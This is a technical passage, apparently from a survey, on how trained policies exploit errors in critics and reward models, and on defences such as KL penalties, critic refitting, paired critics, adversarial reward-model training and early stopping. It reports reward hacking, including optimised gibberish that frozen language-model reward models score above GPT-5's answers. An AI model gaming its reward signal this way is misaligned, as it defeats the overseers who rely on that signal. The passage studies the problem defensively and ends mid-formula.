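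KL terms were still common in research published in 2025 and 2026. *GARDO* describes them as the standard defence against reward hacking in image generators, and Ackermann and colleagues used one as a baseline for their gradient penalty on language models. Methods that train without one are also easy to find, such as the standard version of DRaFT. Nobody seems to have counted how many large training runs use a KL penalty. The count would mean little without the strength of each penalty and the choice of reference model, since methods differ greatly in both.

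Dong and colleagues adjust the strength during training. Their method, TRQAM, is for flow policies, which turn random noise into an action through a series of small steps. It takes the critic's gradient at the finished action, carries it back through the pretrained policy's steps, and trains the new policy to bend each step accordingly. Like an attack, then, it follows the gradient of the evaluator's score. Engineers choose a target divergence from the pretrained policy, and after every update the program sets

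β ← max(0, β + η(D − D_target))

where D is a running estimate of the divergence over the whole series of steps and η is a step size. (Dong and colleagues write λ for this weight and use β for its inverse.) If the policy strays too far, β rises until it comes back. The divergence between the finished actions is never larger than the divergence over all the steps, so the target limits both.

Dong and colleagues compared TRQAM with the same method at a fixed strength on 50 simulated movement and manipulation tasks from the benchmark OGBench. After a million training steps on a fixed dataset, TRQAM succeeded in 68% of attempts and the fixed-strength version in 35%. The best other method, which keeps the pretrained policy's steps and learns which noise to feed in, reached 46%. Dong and colleagues tuned TRQAM's target for each group of tasks but took the competitors' settings from an earlier paper's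 search, so the margins may depend partly on tuning.

The fixed-strength method broke down on a second set of tasks, Robomimic. Its success rate at picking up a can fell from over 80% to nearly zero, and its training loss rose above 10²⁰ despite a limit on gradient size. TRQAM stayed stable. A loss that large is a numerical breakdown. The policy may also have exploited the critic, but the success rate doesn't show whether it did.

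Dong and colleagues also tested where the penalty should act. In one version, β adjusted automatically but only weighted an extra term in the training loss. This version also avoided the collapse, and it beat the fixed penalty on both OGBench tasks in the comparison. But with a target of 0.1 nats on Robomimic, its divergence drifted well above the target and its success rate fell. In TRQAM, β instead divides the correction that the policy learns to make at each step, which kept the divergence close to its target throughout. A penalty in the objective therefore doesn't guarantee that the divergence will stay near its target, so engineers need to measure the divergence itself.

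The right divergence target depends on the task. Dong and colleagues tried values from 0.5 to 4 nats, and small ones worked best on all four tasks in their main comparison. On puzzle-4x4, a task with a much larger range of possible states, success kept improving as the target grew. Choosing the target therefore requires some measure of real success, because the two kinds of task can't be told apart from the divergence alone.

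REPPO, the pathwise method of Voelcker and colleagues, instead limits each policy's divergence from the previous one. It measures the divergence in the opposite order, KL(π_old ‖ π_new), which penalises the new policy for abandoning actions the old one used. REPPO estimates this divergence from samples in each state. If the estimate is below 0.1 nats, the update follows the critic's gradient. Otherwise, it ignores the critic and only pulls the policy back toward the previous one.

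Voelcker and colleagues removed four parts of REPPO one at a time: the KL limit, the special loss for training the critic, the normalisation of its layers, and an extra prediction task. Performance fell below PPO's only when they removed the KL limit. So even when the critic is refit on every batch, the policy can't safely follow it without a limit.

But small moves can still add up. For a policy with fixed Gaussian noise σ, a limit of 0.1 nats lets the mean action move by √0.2 σ, or about 0.45σ, per batch. REPPO's standard run of 50 million steps contains about 381 batches. If every move went in the same direction, the mean could end 170σ from where it started. By itself, REPPO's limit only delays an exploit. It helps because new data arrive between moves and can correct the critic before the policy has gone far.

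### When the reference moves

The same thing happens to a penalty with a fixed reference if engineers occasionally replace the reference model with the current policy. Suppose each round of training reaches its optimum before the replacement. The first round multiplies the reference probabilities by exp(S/β), the second multiplies the result by the same factor again, and after n rounds the policy is

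π_n(x) ∝ π₀(x) exp(nS(x)/β)

A single round with a penalty n times weaker would give the same policy. The threshold for an exploit falls to β ln(1/v)/n, and the shift along a false slope grows to nσ₀²g/β. When the reference is replaced each round, the penalty therefore delays exploits instead of capping their share of outputs. With β = 0.1, the exploit with a probability of one in a million and a surplus of 0.5 makes up 0.015% of outputs after one round, 2% after two, 77% after three and 99.8% after four.

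For the robot, the first round ends at (0.5, 0.75), with a true value of −0.81. A second round, starting from there with the same penalty, ends at (0.75, 1.125), with a true value of −1.33, which is worse than no training. Further rounds approach the critic's false optimum at (1, 1.5).

Engineers still have a good reason to move the reference, because a fixed one holds back real discoveries along with exploits. *GARDO* trained a generator to draw between one and nine objects, then tested it on drawing ten. The untrained generator succeeded 1% of the time. Training raised this to 9% with a KL penalty of strength 0.04, 27% with a strength of 0.01, and 28% with no penalty. GARDO's method, which moves the reference, reached 38%.

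That method replaces the reference when the divergence passes 0.0001 or after 100 updates, whichever comes first. It also penalises only suspicious images, which at first are the 10% whose rank under the training reward most exceeds their average rank under two other evaluators. It learns from sampled images and doesn't take gradients through the evaluator. The effect of moving the reference follows from the objective, so it carries over to pathwise training, but the number of steps may not.

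In its main test, *GARDO* rewarded the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for drawing legible text. HPSv3, a newer model of human preference, scored the images but was not used in training.

| Training | Updates | Text accuracy | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 600 | 0.93 | 8.11 | 18.15 |
| Fixed reference, β = 0.01 | 600 | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
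| GARDO | 600 | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.60 |
| GARDO | 1,400 | 0.96 | 9.51 | 21.03 |

At 600 updates, GARDO's method nearly matched the unpenalised run's reward with almost none of its damage. By 1,400 updates, text accuracy had risen further, but the HPSv3 score had fallen below the untrained generator's. GenEval accuracy also fell from 0.65 to 0.60, compared with 0.63 before training. These declines are small, but they are what one would expect if the method only delays the damage. The comparison doesn't test moving the reference and penalising selected images separately, so the results don't show how much each contributes to the protection.

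A decline over time doesn't prove that the moving reference caused it, either. *GARDO* also reports a run with another sampling method, DiffusionNFT, and an ordinary KL penalty of strength 0.04. Between 400 and 1,200 updates, its reward on GenEval rose from 0.72 to 0.90, while HPSv3 fell from 11.51 to 10.04. A separate rating of visual appeal fell from 4.87 to 4.55, further below the untrained generator's 5.07. A capped policy can get steadily worse until it reaches the cap, and a short run may end too early to show where the cap is.

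## Does retraining the evaluator on fresh data remove the errors?

Retraining is meant to remove the evaluator's errors, whereas a KL penalty leaves them in place and limits how far the policy moves towards them.

### How new returns correct a critic

Suppose the critic overrates some action. The policy moves towards that action, performs it, and receives a lower return than the critic predicted. The next refit lowers the critic's score for that action, which changes the gradient the policy follows. If each refit closes 20% of the gap between the predicted and actual return, about 11% of the gap (0.8¹⁰) remains after ten refits and about 1% after twenty.

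The robot's critic adds an erroneous term, 3a₂, to the true value, so without refits the policy ends at (1, 1.5). We now assume that each refit shrinks the term's coefficient, initially 3, by 20%, and that the policy's step size is still 0.1.

| Policy steps per refit | Largest twist | True value after 10 steps | True value after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | −0.17 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 1.34 | −1.80 | −0.04 |
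| No refits | 1.50 | −1.80 | −2.25 |

With a refit after every step, the wrist twists for a while, but the true value still rises at every step because the push improves faster than the twist does harm. With ten steps between refits, the policy becomes worse than the untrained one, whose value is −1, before it recovers. Refitting eventually blocks the exploit in both cases.

Assuming that every refit removes 20% of the remaining error is optimistic. Suppose each refit is a single gradient step on the squared prediction error. The error at a twist of a₂ is the false slope times a₂, so the step changes the slope in proportion to a₂², and small twists correct it slowly. If the first refit, at a twist of 1.5, removes 20% of the error and the policy then always moves to the action the critic scores highest, 42% of the error remains after ten refits instead of 11%. Random exploration helps because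 it keeps adding larger twists to the data.

Refitting also corrects overrated actions more reliably than underrated ones. The policy avoids an action that the critic scores too low, so the fresh data includes no returns that would correct the score. As a result, the policy misses some good actions, but these errors don't create exploits.

### What can defeat the loop

One failure already in the table is a policy that changes faster than the critic. Engineers often cause this deliberately by updating the networks several times for each step taken in the environment, because new experience is hard to collect. In *Adaptive Ensemble Aggregation for Actor-Critics*, Werge, Wu and colleagues (2025) warn that repeated updates on the same data amplify a bias before corrective information arrives. Consistent with this warning, D'Oro and Jaśkowski (2020) found in *How to Learn a Useful Critic?* that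 making ten updates per step could hurt performance, for instance on a simulated task called Pusher. One remedy is to update the policy less often than the critic. Werge and colleagues update their critics several times per step but the policy only once, and Fujimoto and colleagues delay TD3's policy updates to give the critic's estimates time to settle.

A refit can also create errors elsewhere. The critic uses the same weights for all states and actions, so lowering its score for one action shifts its scores for others. Fujimoto and colleagues note that each update reduces the error on a small batch of data and guarantees nothing outside that batch. Suppose every refit removes 20% of the error that the policy is exploiting, but the policy then finds a new error of size 0.1. Starting from 3, the total follows

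x ← 0.8x + 0.1

and settles at 0.5. No single error survives for long, but the policy always has something to exploit.

The most serious problem is that most critics learn partly from their own estimates, through the target r + γQ(s′, a′), because waiting for complete returns would take whole episodes of data. If every step adds an error e in the same direction, the errors accumulate to

e + γe + γ²e + … = e / (1 − γ)

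With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.1 at every step adds up to 10. Independent errors that average zero mostly cancel, so their standard deviation grows only by a factor of 1/√(1 − γ²), or about 7, rather than 100. The policy prevents some of this cancellation, since it moves towards actions whose errors are positive.

### Overestimated values and paired critics

Choosing the highest of several noisy scores produces overestimates even when each score is unbiased. Suppose several actions are equally good and the critic's errors on them are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The highest score is then too high by an average of 0.56 with two actions, 1.54 with ten, and 2.51 with a hundred.

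A policy trained by pathwise gradients takes small steps instead of comparing all actions, so it wasn't obvious that it would have the same problem. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that it does. Let "new" be the policy after a small step along the learned critic's gradient, and "ideal" the policy after an equally long step along the true gradient. With Q for the learned critic's average score and V for the true value,

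Q(new) ≥ Q(ideal) ≥ V(ideal) ≥ V(new)

The outer inequalities hold because each gradient gives the best direction for its own function. The middle one is the assumption that the critic does not underrate the ideal policy on average. For the robot's first step, the four numbers are 0.17, −0.41, −0.41 and −0.73, so a single update produces an overestimate of 0.90.

They then measured the effect in DDPG on the simulated robots Hopper and Walker2d. During a million time steps of training, they compared the critic's average score for 10,000 states with the average return from 1,000 episodes that followed the current policy. The critic clearly overestimated on both robots even though it kept learning from new experience, so refitting alone does not remove a critic's errors.

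However, an overestimate becomes a harmful exploit only when the critic overrates some actions more than others, which an average over states doesn't measure. If the critic scored every action 100 too high, its gradient would be exactly right and the policy would learn normally. Fujimoto and colleagues are concerned about a feedback loop in which a poor critic rates poor actions highly and the policy then chooses them more often.

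Their remedy is to train two critics and use the lower estimate in the target:

y = r + γ min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′))

They had tried two older ideas first. Taking the estimate from a slightly outdated copy of the critic made little difference, because the policy changes so slowly that the two copies nearly agree. Training two policies, each with a critic that learned from the other critic's estimates, worked better but left some overestimation, because both critics learned from the same stored experience.

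The minimum of two independent, unbiased estimates with standard deviation σ is too low by 0.56σ on average. Fujimoto and colleagues accept this bias because the policy avoids underrated actions and therefore doesn't spread their errors. Taking the minimum also gives higher values to states where the critics' estimates vary little. In their measurements, this method greatly reduced overestimation.

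But taking the minimum of two critics doesn't remove an error they share. If the wrist hardly moves in the stored data, both critics may learn the same false 3a₂ term, and the minimum will still include all of it. TD3 also uses the minimum only to compute the target, and updates the policy with the gradient of one critic. SAC uses the minimum for both.

Werge and colleagues let training decide how cautious to be. Their method combines a larger set of critics, typically ten, into

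average score + κ × disagreement

where disagreement is the average absolute difference between pairs of critics. One value of κ applies to the critics' targets and another to the score that the policy maximises, and the program adjusts both as it goes. The κ for the targets quickly became negative, which means caution, while the κ for the policy stayed neutral or slightly positive. On most of 14 control tasks, the method outperformed a leading alternative. This suggests that caution matters more in the targets, where errors accumulate, than in the score the policy climbs. Still, the adjustment compares critics with their own targets, so it has no way to detect an error common to all of them.

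### Accurate values with inaccurate gradients

Refitting makes the critic's values more accurate, but a pathwise update uses only its gradient. Suppose the critic for a single action a has the error

0.01 sin(1000a)

Suppose the critic's error at action a is 0.01 sin(1000a). The error never exceeds 0.01 in size, so it would be hard to detect from returns, but its slope is 10 cos(1000a), which can be as large as 10. If the true value is −(a − 1)² and the policy starts at a = 0, the true slope there is 2, while the critic's slope near that point ranges from about −8 to 12.

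A gradient this wrong doesn't produce a serious exploit, because the policy can gain at most 0.02 in false score from the ripple. With tiny steps, the policy stops at the nearest ripple, less than 0.01 from where it started, and never learns the task, while large steps make it jump around. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 to the action smooths away about 99% of the ripple.

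Smoothness rules out such cases. If an error never exceeds ε and its second derivative never exceeds H, its slope can't exceed √(2εH). For ε = 0.01 and H = 1, the limit is about 0.14. Critics trained only on values rely on some smoothness, and D'Oro and Jaśkowski call the usual assumptions about it hazy.

They proved that, for a deterministic policy, the difference between the true policy gradient and the one computed from the critic is at most

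L/(1 − γ) × E‖∇ₐ(Q − V)‖

where V(s, a) is the true value of an action and L limits how strongly the policy's weights can move its actions. The error in the critic's values does not appear in this bound at all. Only the slope of the error does.

Their method, MAGE, therefore trains the critic's gradient directly. The usual loss for a critic is based on the mismatch between its target and its prediction, δ = r + γQ(s′, μ(s′)) − Q(s, a). MAGE minimises

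‖∇ₐδ‖ + 0.2|δ|

The first term measures how the mismatch would change if the action changed slightly. That depends on how the action affects the next state, so MAGE also learns a differentiable model of the environment. The loss also has to include the mismatch itself, because training on the first term alone got stuck in useless solutions.

D'Oro and Jaśkowski tested how accurate an ordinary critic's gradients are on a simulated pendulum, where they could calculate the true gradients. They fixed a random policy and trained only the critic. MAGE's critic gradually learned accurate gradients, while the ordinary critic completely failed to predict them. On a set of simulated robots, MAGE learned at least as fast as the alternatives over the first 100,000 steps, but it needed about twice the computing time of an otherwise identical method with an ordinary critic.

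D'Oro and Jaśkowski acknowledge the puzzle that ordinary critics train reasonably good policies even when their gradients are very different from the true ones. This may be partly because a policy shares its weights across many states, so slopes that are unrelated from state to state mostly cancel. MAGE's better gradients made learning faster, but its final performance only matched TD3's, so there is little sign that wrong gradients had been leading ordinary policies into lasting exploits.

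More recent work shows that training the gradient has its own difficulties. Debes and Tuytelaars (2026), in *Distributional Value Gradients for Stochastic Environments*, report that methods such as MAGE struggle when the environment is noisy, because the same action can then lead to different gradients. Their critic learns a whole distribution of possible returns and gradients. They prove that repeated updates of this critic converge if

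γκ < 1

where κ grows with how sharply the environment and the policy respond to small changes. At γ = 0.99, κ must stay below about 1.01. If the physics makes κ equal to 1.1, the guarantee requires γ below 0.91, so the critic can look ahead only about 11 steps instead of 100. Training may still work without the guarantee, but gradient errors can then grow as they pass from one step to the next. Debes and Tuytelaars add that critics trained on gradients still overestimate values, so they use two critics and discard the highest estimates.

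### Critics that get no fresh returns

In offline training, the policy never tries its own actions, so the critic can overrate one of them indefinitely. The policy update takes the critic's gradient at the policy's action, which may lie where the dataset has no examples.

Dong, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Q-Learning with Scalar Adjoint Matching*, address this with a penalty on the critic. Their method, SQAM, is a simpler successor to TRQAM, the trust-region method that limits divergence from the pretrained policy. It adds to the critic's loss

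c × (Q(s, a_π) − Q(s, a_data))

where a_π is the action that the current policy generates and a_data is the action in the dataset. Training lowers the critic's score for the policy's action relative to the recorded one, at exactly the point where the policy takes its gradient. Trabucco and colleagues' design method did something similar when it lowered the scores of inputs found by gradient ascent. In SQAM, the policy itself finds those inputs.

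On two hard block-manipulation tasks, Dong and colleagues compared the value penalty with other ways to restrain a critic. Neither training the critic only on recorded actions nor penalising the distance between the policy's action and the recorded one helped much. Penalising the size of the critic's gradient at the policy's action helped, and the value penalty helped most. Knowing which actions the policy chooses therefore seems to matter more than general caution.

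The need for the penalty depended on how directly the policy used the critic's gradient. TRQAM passes that gradient back through the pretrained policy's steps, while SQAM only rescales it and applies it at every step. The same penalty improved TRQAM far less than SQAM. SQAM needed a better critic, and its update is closer to an attacker's step because the policy's own derivatives don't filter the gradient.

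After a million training steps on fixed data, SQAM succeeded in 75% of attempts across 50 tasks, compared with 68% for TRQAM. SQAM did better on the four-block tasks, with 54% against TRQAM's 19%, but worse on the two-block tasks, with 58% against 81%. Dong and colleagues had switched the penalty off for the two-block tasks, where a strong penalty lowered performance.

That failure points to a weakness of the penalty: it contains no new information about the task, so it lowers the score of a good new action as readily as that of an exploit. Only trying the action can show which it is. In a test on a real two-armed robot, a policy trained on demonstrations succeeded in 26 of 90 attempts, 30 at each of three tasks. Offline training with SQAM raised this to 41, and a further phase in which the robot practised the tasks raised it to 53. Longer training may explain part of the last gain, but we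 would expect such a gain if fresh returns correct errors that a penalty can't.

A policy trained without the critic's gradient can still learn from the critic's errors. Offline methods often use advantage-weighted regression, which copies recorded actions and weights each by exp(A/τ), where A is the critic's estimate of how much better than average the action is. With τ = 0.1, overrating an action by 0.5 multiplies its weight by about 148. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proves that errors in A raise the variance of this update exponentially, while the variance of the paper's own pathwise update grows only linearly with the variance of the critic's error. But weighted regression can only copy actions from the dataset, which keeps it away from exploits that the dataset doesn't contain.

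### Returns from a frozen reward model

So far, the returns have come from the real task. When a reward model supplies them, the critic's total error has two parts:

Q − V = (Q − V_R) + (V_R − V)

Here V is the true value, and V_R is the total score the reward model would give. Fresh experience shrinks the first part, which is the critic's error in predicting that score, but has no effect on the second, which is the reward model's own error.

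Suppose the robot's critic starts out perfect, but the reward model adds a false 3a₂ to each action's value, so twisting the wrist receives a high score. Each refit moves the critic toward the reward model's scores. If a refit closes 20% of the gap, the critic's slope reaches 2.68 after ten refits and approaches 3, and the policy goes to (1, 1.5). The loop that removed the exploit earlier now leads the policy to it, so making the critic better at predicting the reward model's scores can make the true outcome worse.

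Many language models learn without a critic, from the reward model's scores for finished replies. Training can then exploit only the reward model's errors, and collecting new replies doesn't reduce those errors unless someone judges the replies.

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) show how large that error can be in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*. They trained a language model to raise the score of a frozen reward model that had ranked first on the benchmark RewardBench 2. The training used score-function gradients and no KL penalty, and it allowed outputs that were not natural language. The table gives the average scores in the two versions of the experiment.

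| Text | Average score | Share scoring above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answers by GPT-5 | 17.48 | – |
| Random gibberish | −3.42 | 0% |
| Trained gibberish, first version | 33.64 | 97.6% |
| Trained gibberish, second version | 43.78 | 100% |

A second reward model, built on a different language model, also preferred trained gibberish to GPT-5's answers in over 90% of cases.

Adding random gibberish, labelled as bad, to the training examples would improve the reward model very little, because it already scores such text low. The useful examples are the ones that an optimiser finds. Some of these may be hard to catch from an excerpt. In one version of the experiment, the first 1,792 tokens of a typical text scored about 7 and the full 2,048 tokens scored above 30, so a judge's verdict on shorter excerpts would not have corrected the error.

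An ordinary KL penalty would probably have kept a policy away from most of these texts, because they are extremely unlikely under a normal language model. The experiment shows that a fixed reward model can give such texts high scores, but it doesn't show that typical training would produce them. The texts were found without gradients from the reward model, so a pathwise optimiser that could reach them would find the same high scores. Zhang and colleagues suggest training reward models on such examples as future work.

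### Training a reward model on its own exploits

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, had already tried this with more readable text. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had proposed searching for outputs on which a reward model and human judges disagree. Bukharin and colleagues considered human judges too expensive for this search, so their method, Adv-RM, uses a second reward model to find suspicious outputs.

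Adv-RM trains a language model to maximise

R₁(x, y) − λR₂(x, y)

where R₁ is the reward model under attack, R₂ is the other one, x is the prompt and y is the reply. The weight λ is well above 1. A reply counts only if R₁ scores it higher than the average reply from the model before training. The search therefore looks for replies that R₁ likes and R₂ dislikes strongly. It uses score-function gradients.

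A filter keeps the replies with unusually large disagreement. The program pairs each one with an ordinary reply that scored above average and labels the ordinary reply as better, without human input. It adds about 1,000 of these pairs to the original human judgements, trains a new reward model on the combined data, and repeats the attack on the new model.

The attack worked on three highly rated reward models. One gave high scores to replies that repeated the prompt, another to long replies with gibberish in the middle, and the third to replies without punctuation. The table shows how often different judges agreed that the reply the reward model preferred was the worse one.

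| Reward model under attack | Human judges | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion weights | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion weights | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron, 340 billion weights | 79% | 76% | 82% |

Four people judged 50 pairs per method, so the human figures are uncertain by several points. They still show that people can recognise most of these exploits. For two of the models, people did not confirm about a fifth of the pairs, which suggests that some of Adv-RM's automatic labels are wrong or doubtful. Llama 405B confirmed only 24% of the exploits of a reward model built on a smaller Llama, perhaps because the two share some errors. This result is a reason for caution about replacing human judges with a language model.

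Bukharin and colleagues also compared ordinary training with Adv-RM's directed search for exploits. They used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained a policy against a smaller one for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. They counted a reply as a successful attack only if it scored above average with the small model and far below average with the large one. By this strict definition, 1.3% of the policy's replies were successful attacks, compared with 100% for Adv-RM. The overtrained policy often wrote good replies with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. The same reward model therefore had many exploits that the directed search found and ordinary training mostly missed.

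Retraining seems to delay exploitation of the evaluator's errors more than prevent it. After two rounds of retraining, Adv-RM's attack no longer succeeded, and policies trained on the resulting reward model kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on an ordinary one. In the test with a stand-in for human judgement, peak performance rose only slightly, and the main benefit was that performance fell less afterwards.

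The attack's failure after two rounds does not prove that the exploits were gone. Athalye and colleagues showed that defences for image classifiers can defeat one search method and fail against the next. Adv-RM also does not search for replies that both reward models overrate, as Bukharin and colleagues point out. These shared errors may well include preferences for length or flattery that come from the human judgements.

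Performance was best with about 1,000 adversarial pairs and fell with more, possibly because the examples were too similar. The procedure tripled the computing time, from 224 to 672 GPU-hours. On the benchmark RewardBench, the retrained model scored 84.0 and the ordinary one 83.3, a difference too small to reveal the gain in robustness.

### Does each round need to withstand only a little optimisation?

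FAR.AI's 2023 essay argued that a policy will learn to exploit a vulnerable evaluator during training. One answer is to retrain the reward model regularly on people's judgments of the policy's latest outputs, so that each version needs to hold up only until the next one replaces it.

There is a good argument that retraining removes the errors. Suppose an exploit starts with a probability of one in a million, and each round can move the policy by at most 0.1 nats. Even if all of that movement went toward the exploit, its share of outputs would rise to only about 1.2% in the first round. A sample of 1,000 outputs would then contain about a dozen examples for people to judge, before the exploit had done much damage. If the judges missed them, the share could reach about 9% after the second round and 24% after the third, so the exploit becomes easier to notice as it becomes more harmful. Labelling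 the policy's own outputs directs attention to the errors that matter, which no fixed dataset can do.

The argument depends on the human judges being right. If they overrate the robot's twist by 0.5a₂, repeated labelling reduces the false slope from 3 to 0.5 and no further, so the policy settles at a twist of 0.25. The harm here is small, with a true value of −0.06, but more rounds will not remove it. The judges' share of the error may be much larger for flattery or confident mistakes.

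Whether retraining removes the errors also depends on how often people can judge the policy's outputs. A game returns its score after every episode at no cost, while human judgements take time and money. A policy may therefore take many more steps between corrections of a reward model than between corrections of a critic, as in the case of the robot that became worse than an untrained one before it recovered. Engineers can limit how much the policy changes in each round, but this slows training. Where a single bad output would be disastrous, they cannot wait for even a dozen bad examples to retrain on, so the reward model has to be right before the policy acts on it.

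Finally, each round has to remove more error than it creates. FAR.AI's pessimism would be justified if every retrained model had new exploits as near and as large as the old ones. Adv-RM's results are some evidence against that, since its attack became harder to carry out with each round. But two rounds with automatic labels don't show what would happen over many rounds with human judges.

### Adversarial training and generative adversarial networks

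Repeatedly retraining the evaluator on fresh data resembles adversarial training, the standard defence for image classifiers, which teaches them to give attacked images their original labels. Those labels are already known, but the correct score for a policy's new output has to come from a real return or a judge.

Adversarial training also searches for errors around every image separately, while refitting a critic tests it only on what the current policy does. The critic becomes accurate near that policy but may remain badly wrong elsewhere. This is often enough if the policy changes slowly, though a determined attacker would still fool the critic. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that a little retraining also did not make a network safe from universal patterns, which cause errors across many images.

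Generative adversarial networks (GANs) are a closer match. A generator produces images, and a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real photographs. The generator learns by pathwise gradients through the discriminator, so it is trained to fool an evaluator. If the discriminator were frozen, the generator could settle on any pattern that the discriminator misclassifies as a photograph. Because the discriminator keeps learning from the generator's latest images, such patterns stop working, and successful GANs produce realistic pictures. Pathwise training against an imperfect network can therefore succeed if the network keeps learning. But the discriminator is always trained on correct labels, since the program knows which images it generated.

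GANs are also known for unstable training, and a small example shows why. Let the evaluator's score be ea, where a is the generator's output, e is a slope that the evaluator learns, and the real data lie at a = 0. If both sides take steps of 0.1,

a ← a + 0.1e

e ← e − 0.1a

then a² + e² grows by 1% in every round. The two numbers circle around zero in a slowly widening spiral, because each responds to where the other has just been. The update for e has the same form as SQAM's penalty, and as the loss in a common variant called the Wasserstein GAN.

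When the critic is for a real task, real rewards make the process steadier than a pure contest. Adding the true reward for an untwisted wrist changes the first line to a ← a + 0.1(e − 2a), and both numbers then shrink towards zero. Keeping old examples also helps, since an evaluator trained only on the latest outputs can stop rejecting the earlier ones it had learned to reject. Bukharin and colleagues add each round's exploits to all the previous data and train the new reward model from scratch.

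## Does stopping early prevent exploitation?

Stopping early doesn't change the training objective. If the objective favours an exploit, stopping only ends the run before the policy reaches it. This works only if engineers know when to stop, and they can't tell that from the evaluator's score. In the robot example, the critic's score kept rising after the true value had peaked.

When the task supplies real rewards, engineers can measure the true return at intervals and keep the best version of the policy. When people have to judge the outputs instead, an easier way to detect when the true return starts to fall would be valuable.

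There may also be no good time to stop. A small step improves the robot's true value only if the critic's gradient lies within 90° of the true gradient. At the usual starting point the angle is 56°, but if the robot starts at the best action, every step lowers its true value. A single policy also has to handle many situations, and its performance may peak at a different time in each. When Ackermann and colleagues trained a maths policy without a penalty, it kept improving on easy questions while it got worse on hard ones, so any stopping point would have favoured one group over the other.

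### Why true reward rises and then falls

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the rise and fall geometrically, for tasks with a finite number of states and actions. They describe a policy by a list of numbers, one for each pair of state and action:

η(s, a) = Σ γᵗ P(the policy is in s and takes a at time t)

Each number in η counts how often the policy takes a particular action in a particular state, with later occasions counting for less. The policy's expected total reward is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the reward for its state-action pair, so it is linear in η. The values of η that policies can achieve form a solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to deterministic policies.

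In this space, the proxy reward and the true reward are each represented by an arrow pointing in the direction in which that reward increases fastest. Training that starts from a random policy inside the solid can move straight along the proxy's arrow, and if the two arrows are less than 90° apart, the true reward rises too. Eventually the path hits a face of the solid and has to turn to slide along it, and each new face turns it again. Once the path points more than 90° away from the true reward's arrow, the true reward falls while the proxy keeps rising.

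To see how this happens in two dimensions, suppose both arrows have length 1 and are 30° apart. The path first follows the proxy's arrow, then slides along a wall at 40° to that arrow, then along another at 70° to it. The table shows how much each reward changes per unit of distance, with the true arrow on either side of the proxy's.

| Stage | Proxy reward | True reward, arrow on the far side from the path | True reward, arrow on the same side as the path |
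|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the solid | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Along the first wall | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.98 |
| Along the second wall | 0.34 | −0.17 | 0.77 |

The proxy reward rises more slowly after each turn. Karwowski and colleagues prove that its rate of increase can never go up if training always takes the steepest available route. As the rate falls, it becomes more likely that the true reward has started to drop.

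### A stopping rule with a guarantee

Their stopping rule uses this slowdown. Let θ be the largest angle that could separate the proxy's arrow from the true one. Before each change of policy, the rule divides the gain in proxy reward by the distance moved in η. Training stops if the result is below

sin θ × the length of the proxy's arrow

(The arrow's length here counts only directions in which policies can differ. The paper's pseudocode prints the inequality the wrong way round, but its theorem is correct.)

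In the example, sin 30° is 0.5, so the rule allows the move along the first wall and stops before the second. If the true arrow lies on the far side from the path, the policy at that corner is the best possible, but if it lies on the same side, stopping gives up further gains. The rule stops there in both cases because the proxy's rate of gain is the same.

If θ is an upper limit on the angle, no step that the rule allows can lower the true reward. If the proxy's rate of gain also never increases along the path, the rule picks the policy on that path with the highest worst-case true reward. Karwowski and colleagues warn that if θ is too small, the result can be as bad as training without the rule.

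The experiments tested the stopping rule on small grids, a grid beside a cliff, branching trees, and random tasks with up to 512 states. Each task used two random reward functions, blended to make proxies at various distances from the true reward. Policies were then computed under increasing optimisation pressure with value iteration, an exact method for small tasks. The experiments therefore used no neural networks, pathwise gradients or score-function gradients.

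The true reward peaked and then dropped in 19.3% of the experiments. Proxies further from the true reward tended to cause larger and earlier drops. The stopping rule prevented every drop, but the average loss of true reward from using it ranged from 10% on the random tasks to 44% on the cliff. About four in five experiments had no drop to prevent, so the rule often gave up reward without any benefit. A line fitted to the results suggests that even when there was a drop, stopping early helped on average only if the drop exceeded about a fifth of the gap between the worst and best policies. Individual results varied widely around that line.

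Karwowski and colleagues also propose a less wasteful use of the rule, which is to decide when to retrain the evaluator. When the rule would stop training, engineers instead collect better information about the true reward, which reduces θ, and then continue. Karwowski and colleagues prove that this procedure ends at the best policy under the true reward if the information becomes accurate enough.

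### Can the rule work for deep networks?

The theorem behind the rule compares any two policies, so it applies whether a pathwise or a score-function update produced them, but the numbers it requires are hard to supply.

For a language model, a state is all the text so far, so η has far too many entries to list. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from samples of the policy's behaviour, but acknowledge that this may be resource-intensive and noisy. The noise matters a great deal because the rule depends on the small difference between two successive estimates.

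Finding θ is harder still. They suggest estimating it from the amount of training data or, where experts can evaluate the true reward, measuring it directly. But the angle depends on every state and action, including exploits that no expert has seen. An estimate based on ordinary text would miss errors like the high scores for gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found. θ could then be too small, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

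A cautious engineer might assume an angle of 80° instead. Its sine is 0.985, so training would have to stop as soon as the proxy's rate of gain fell 1.5% below its maximum, which would allow hardly any training.

The result about early improvement may not carry over to deep networks either. It applies to a policy that starts well inside the solid, whereas a deterministic policy starts at a corner. A pretrained language model starts close to the boundary because it gives most continuations almost no probability. The experiments also used exact values, so they cover errors in the reward but not errors in a learned critic. For deep networks, the useful qualitative lesson is that training has become riskier when the policy's behaviour changes a lot for little extra score.

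### A formula for the rise and fall

An influential early attempt to locate the peak in language models came from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a "gold standard" reward function in place of human judgement, trained reward models to imitate it, and then trained policies on those reward models. For reinforcement learning, which learned from sampled text, they fitted the curve

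true gain = d(a − b ln d)

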